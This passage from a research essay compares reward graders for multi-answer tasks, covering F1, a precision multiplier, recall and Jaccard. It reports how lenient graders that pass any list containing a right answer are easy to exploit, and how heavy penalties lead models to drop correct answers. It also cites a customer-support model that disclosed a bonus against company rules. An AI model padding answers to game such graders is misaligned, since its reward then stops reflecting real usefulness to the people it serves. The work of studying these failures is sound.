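Switching from F1 to the multiplier, with the rest of the reward unchanged, lowered the share of flagged answers from 17.2% to 12.3%. The share of replies that addressed the customer's need rose slightly, from 59.1% to 60.5%. Each run had about 400 answers, so the drop in flagged answers is barely larger than chance would usually produce. The company later deployed a model trained with this formula and several other penalties. The share of conversations closed without a human operator rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, but that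 reflects the whole system, not just the formula.

### When the penalty falls on good answers

When the reference set is incomplete, a stronger penalty on breadth also penalizes correct answers more. In the earlier example of two appropriate tests, the answer key listed only the blood count. A reply that also proposes urinalysis, the other appropriate test, gets 0.67 under F1, 0.50 under the precision multiplier and 0 from EAGER's term. Of the graders discussed here, only recall and the one that passes any list containing a right answer give the reply full marks, and these two are also the easiest to exploit.

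Even a complete reference set doesn't remove the risk, because the model may be unsure which answer is right. If exactly one diagnosis is true, a list of s diagnoses that includes it earns 1/s under the precision multiplier, the same as under Jaccard. The patient with four possible diagnoses would again hear only about appendicitis. If one statute certainly applies and a second might, listing the second raises the expected reward only when its probability is above 59% under the multiplier, compared with 50% under F1.

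The experiments show the same tendency. In EAGER, every reward that Adjali and colleagues added to the baseline reduced the number of extra event details but increased the number of missing ones by between 430 and 2,422. In A2Search, a heavier penalty on imperfect lists led the model to give single answers.

Checking precision against evidence instead of the reference set, as the clinical-note and customer-support studies did, can limit the damage. If a medical guideline supported both tests, the reply with urinalysis would have a precision and recall of 1, even though the reference set listed only the blood count. The grader would then use the reference set only to check that the reply includes the required answers.

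This requires evidence that settles whether an answer is acceptable. A guideline can support a test, but no document shows which of two plausible diseases an undiagnosed patient has. An answer can also be supported without being relevant. In the customer-support study, the model could look up the bonus due to a customer who had referred a friend. If it told the friend about the bonus, its answer would be accurate but would break the company's rules. Stoianov and colleagues needed a separate penalty for such answers, and when they added it to the F1 reward, the share of flagged answers fell from 26.7% to 17.2%.

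Without such evidence, the penalty for wrong entries should depend on how complete the reference set is. A heavy penalty is reasonable if experts have checked every option on a short list. The same penalty would do more harm with protein functions, because their reference sets have large gaps.
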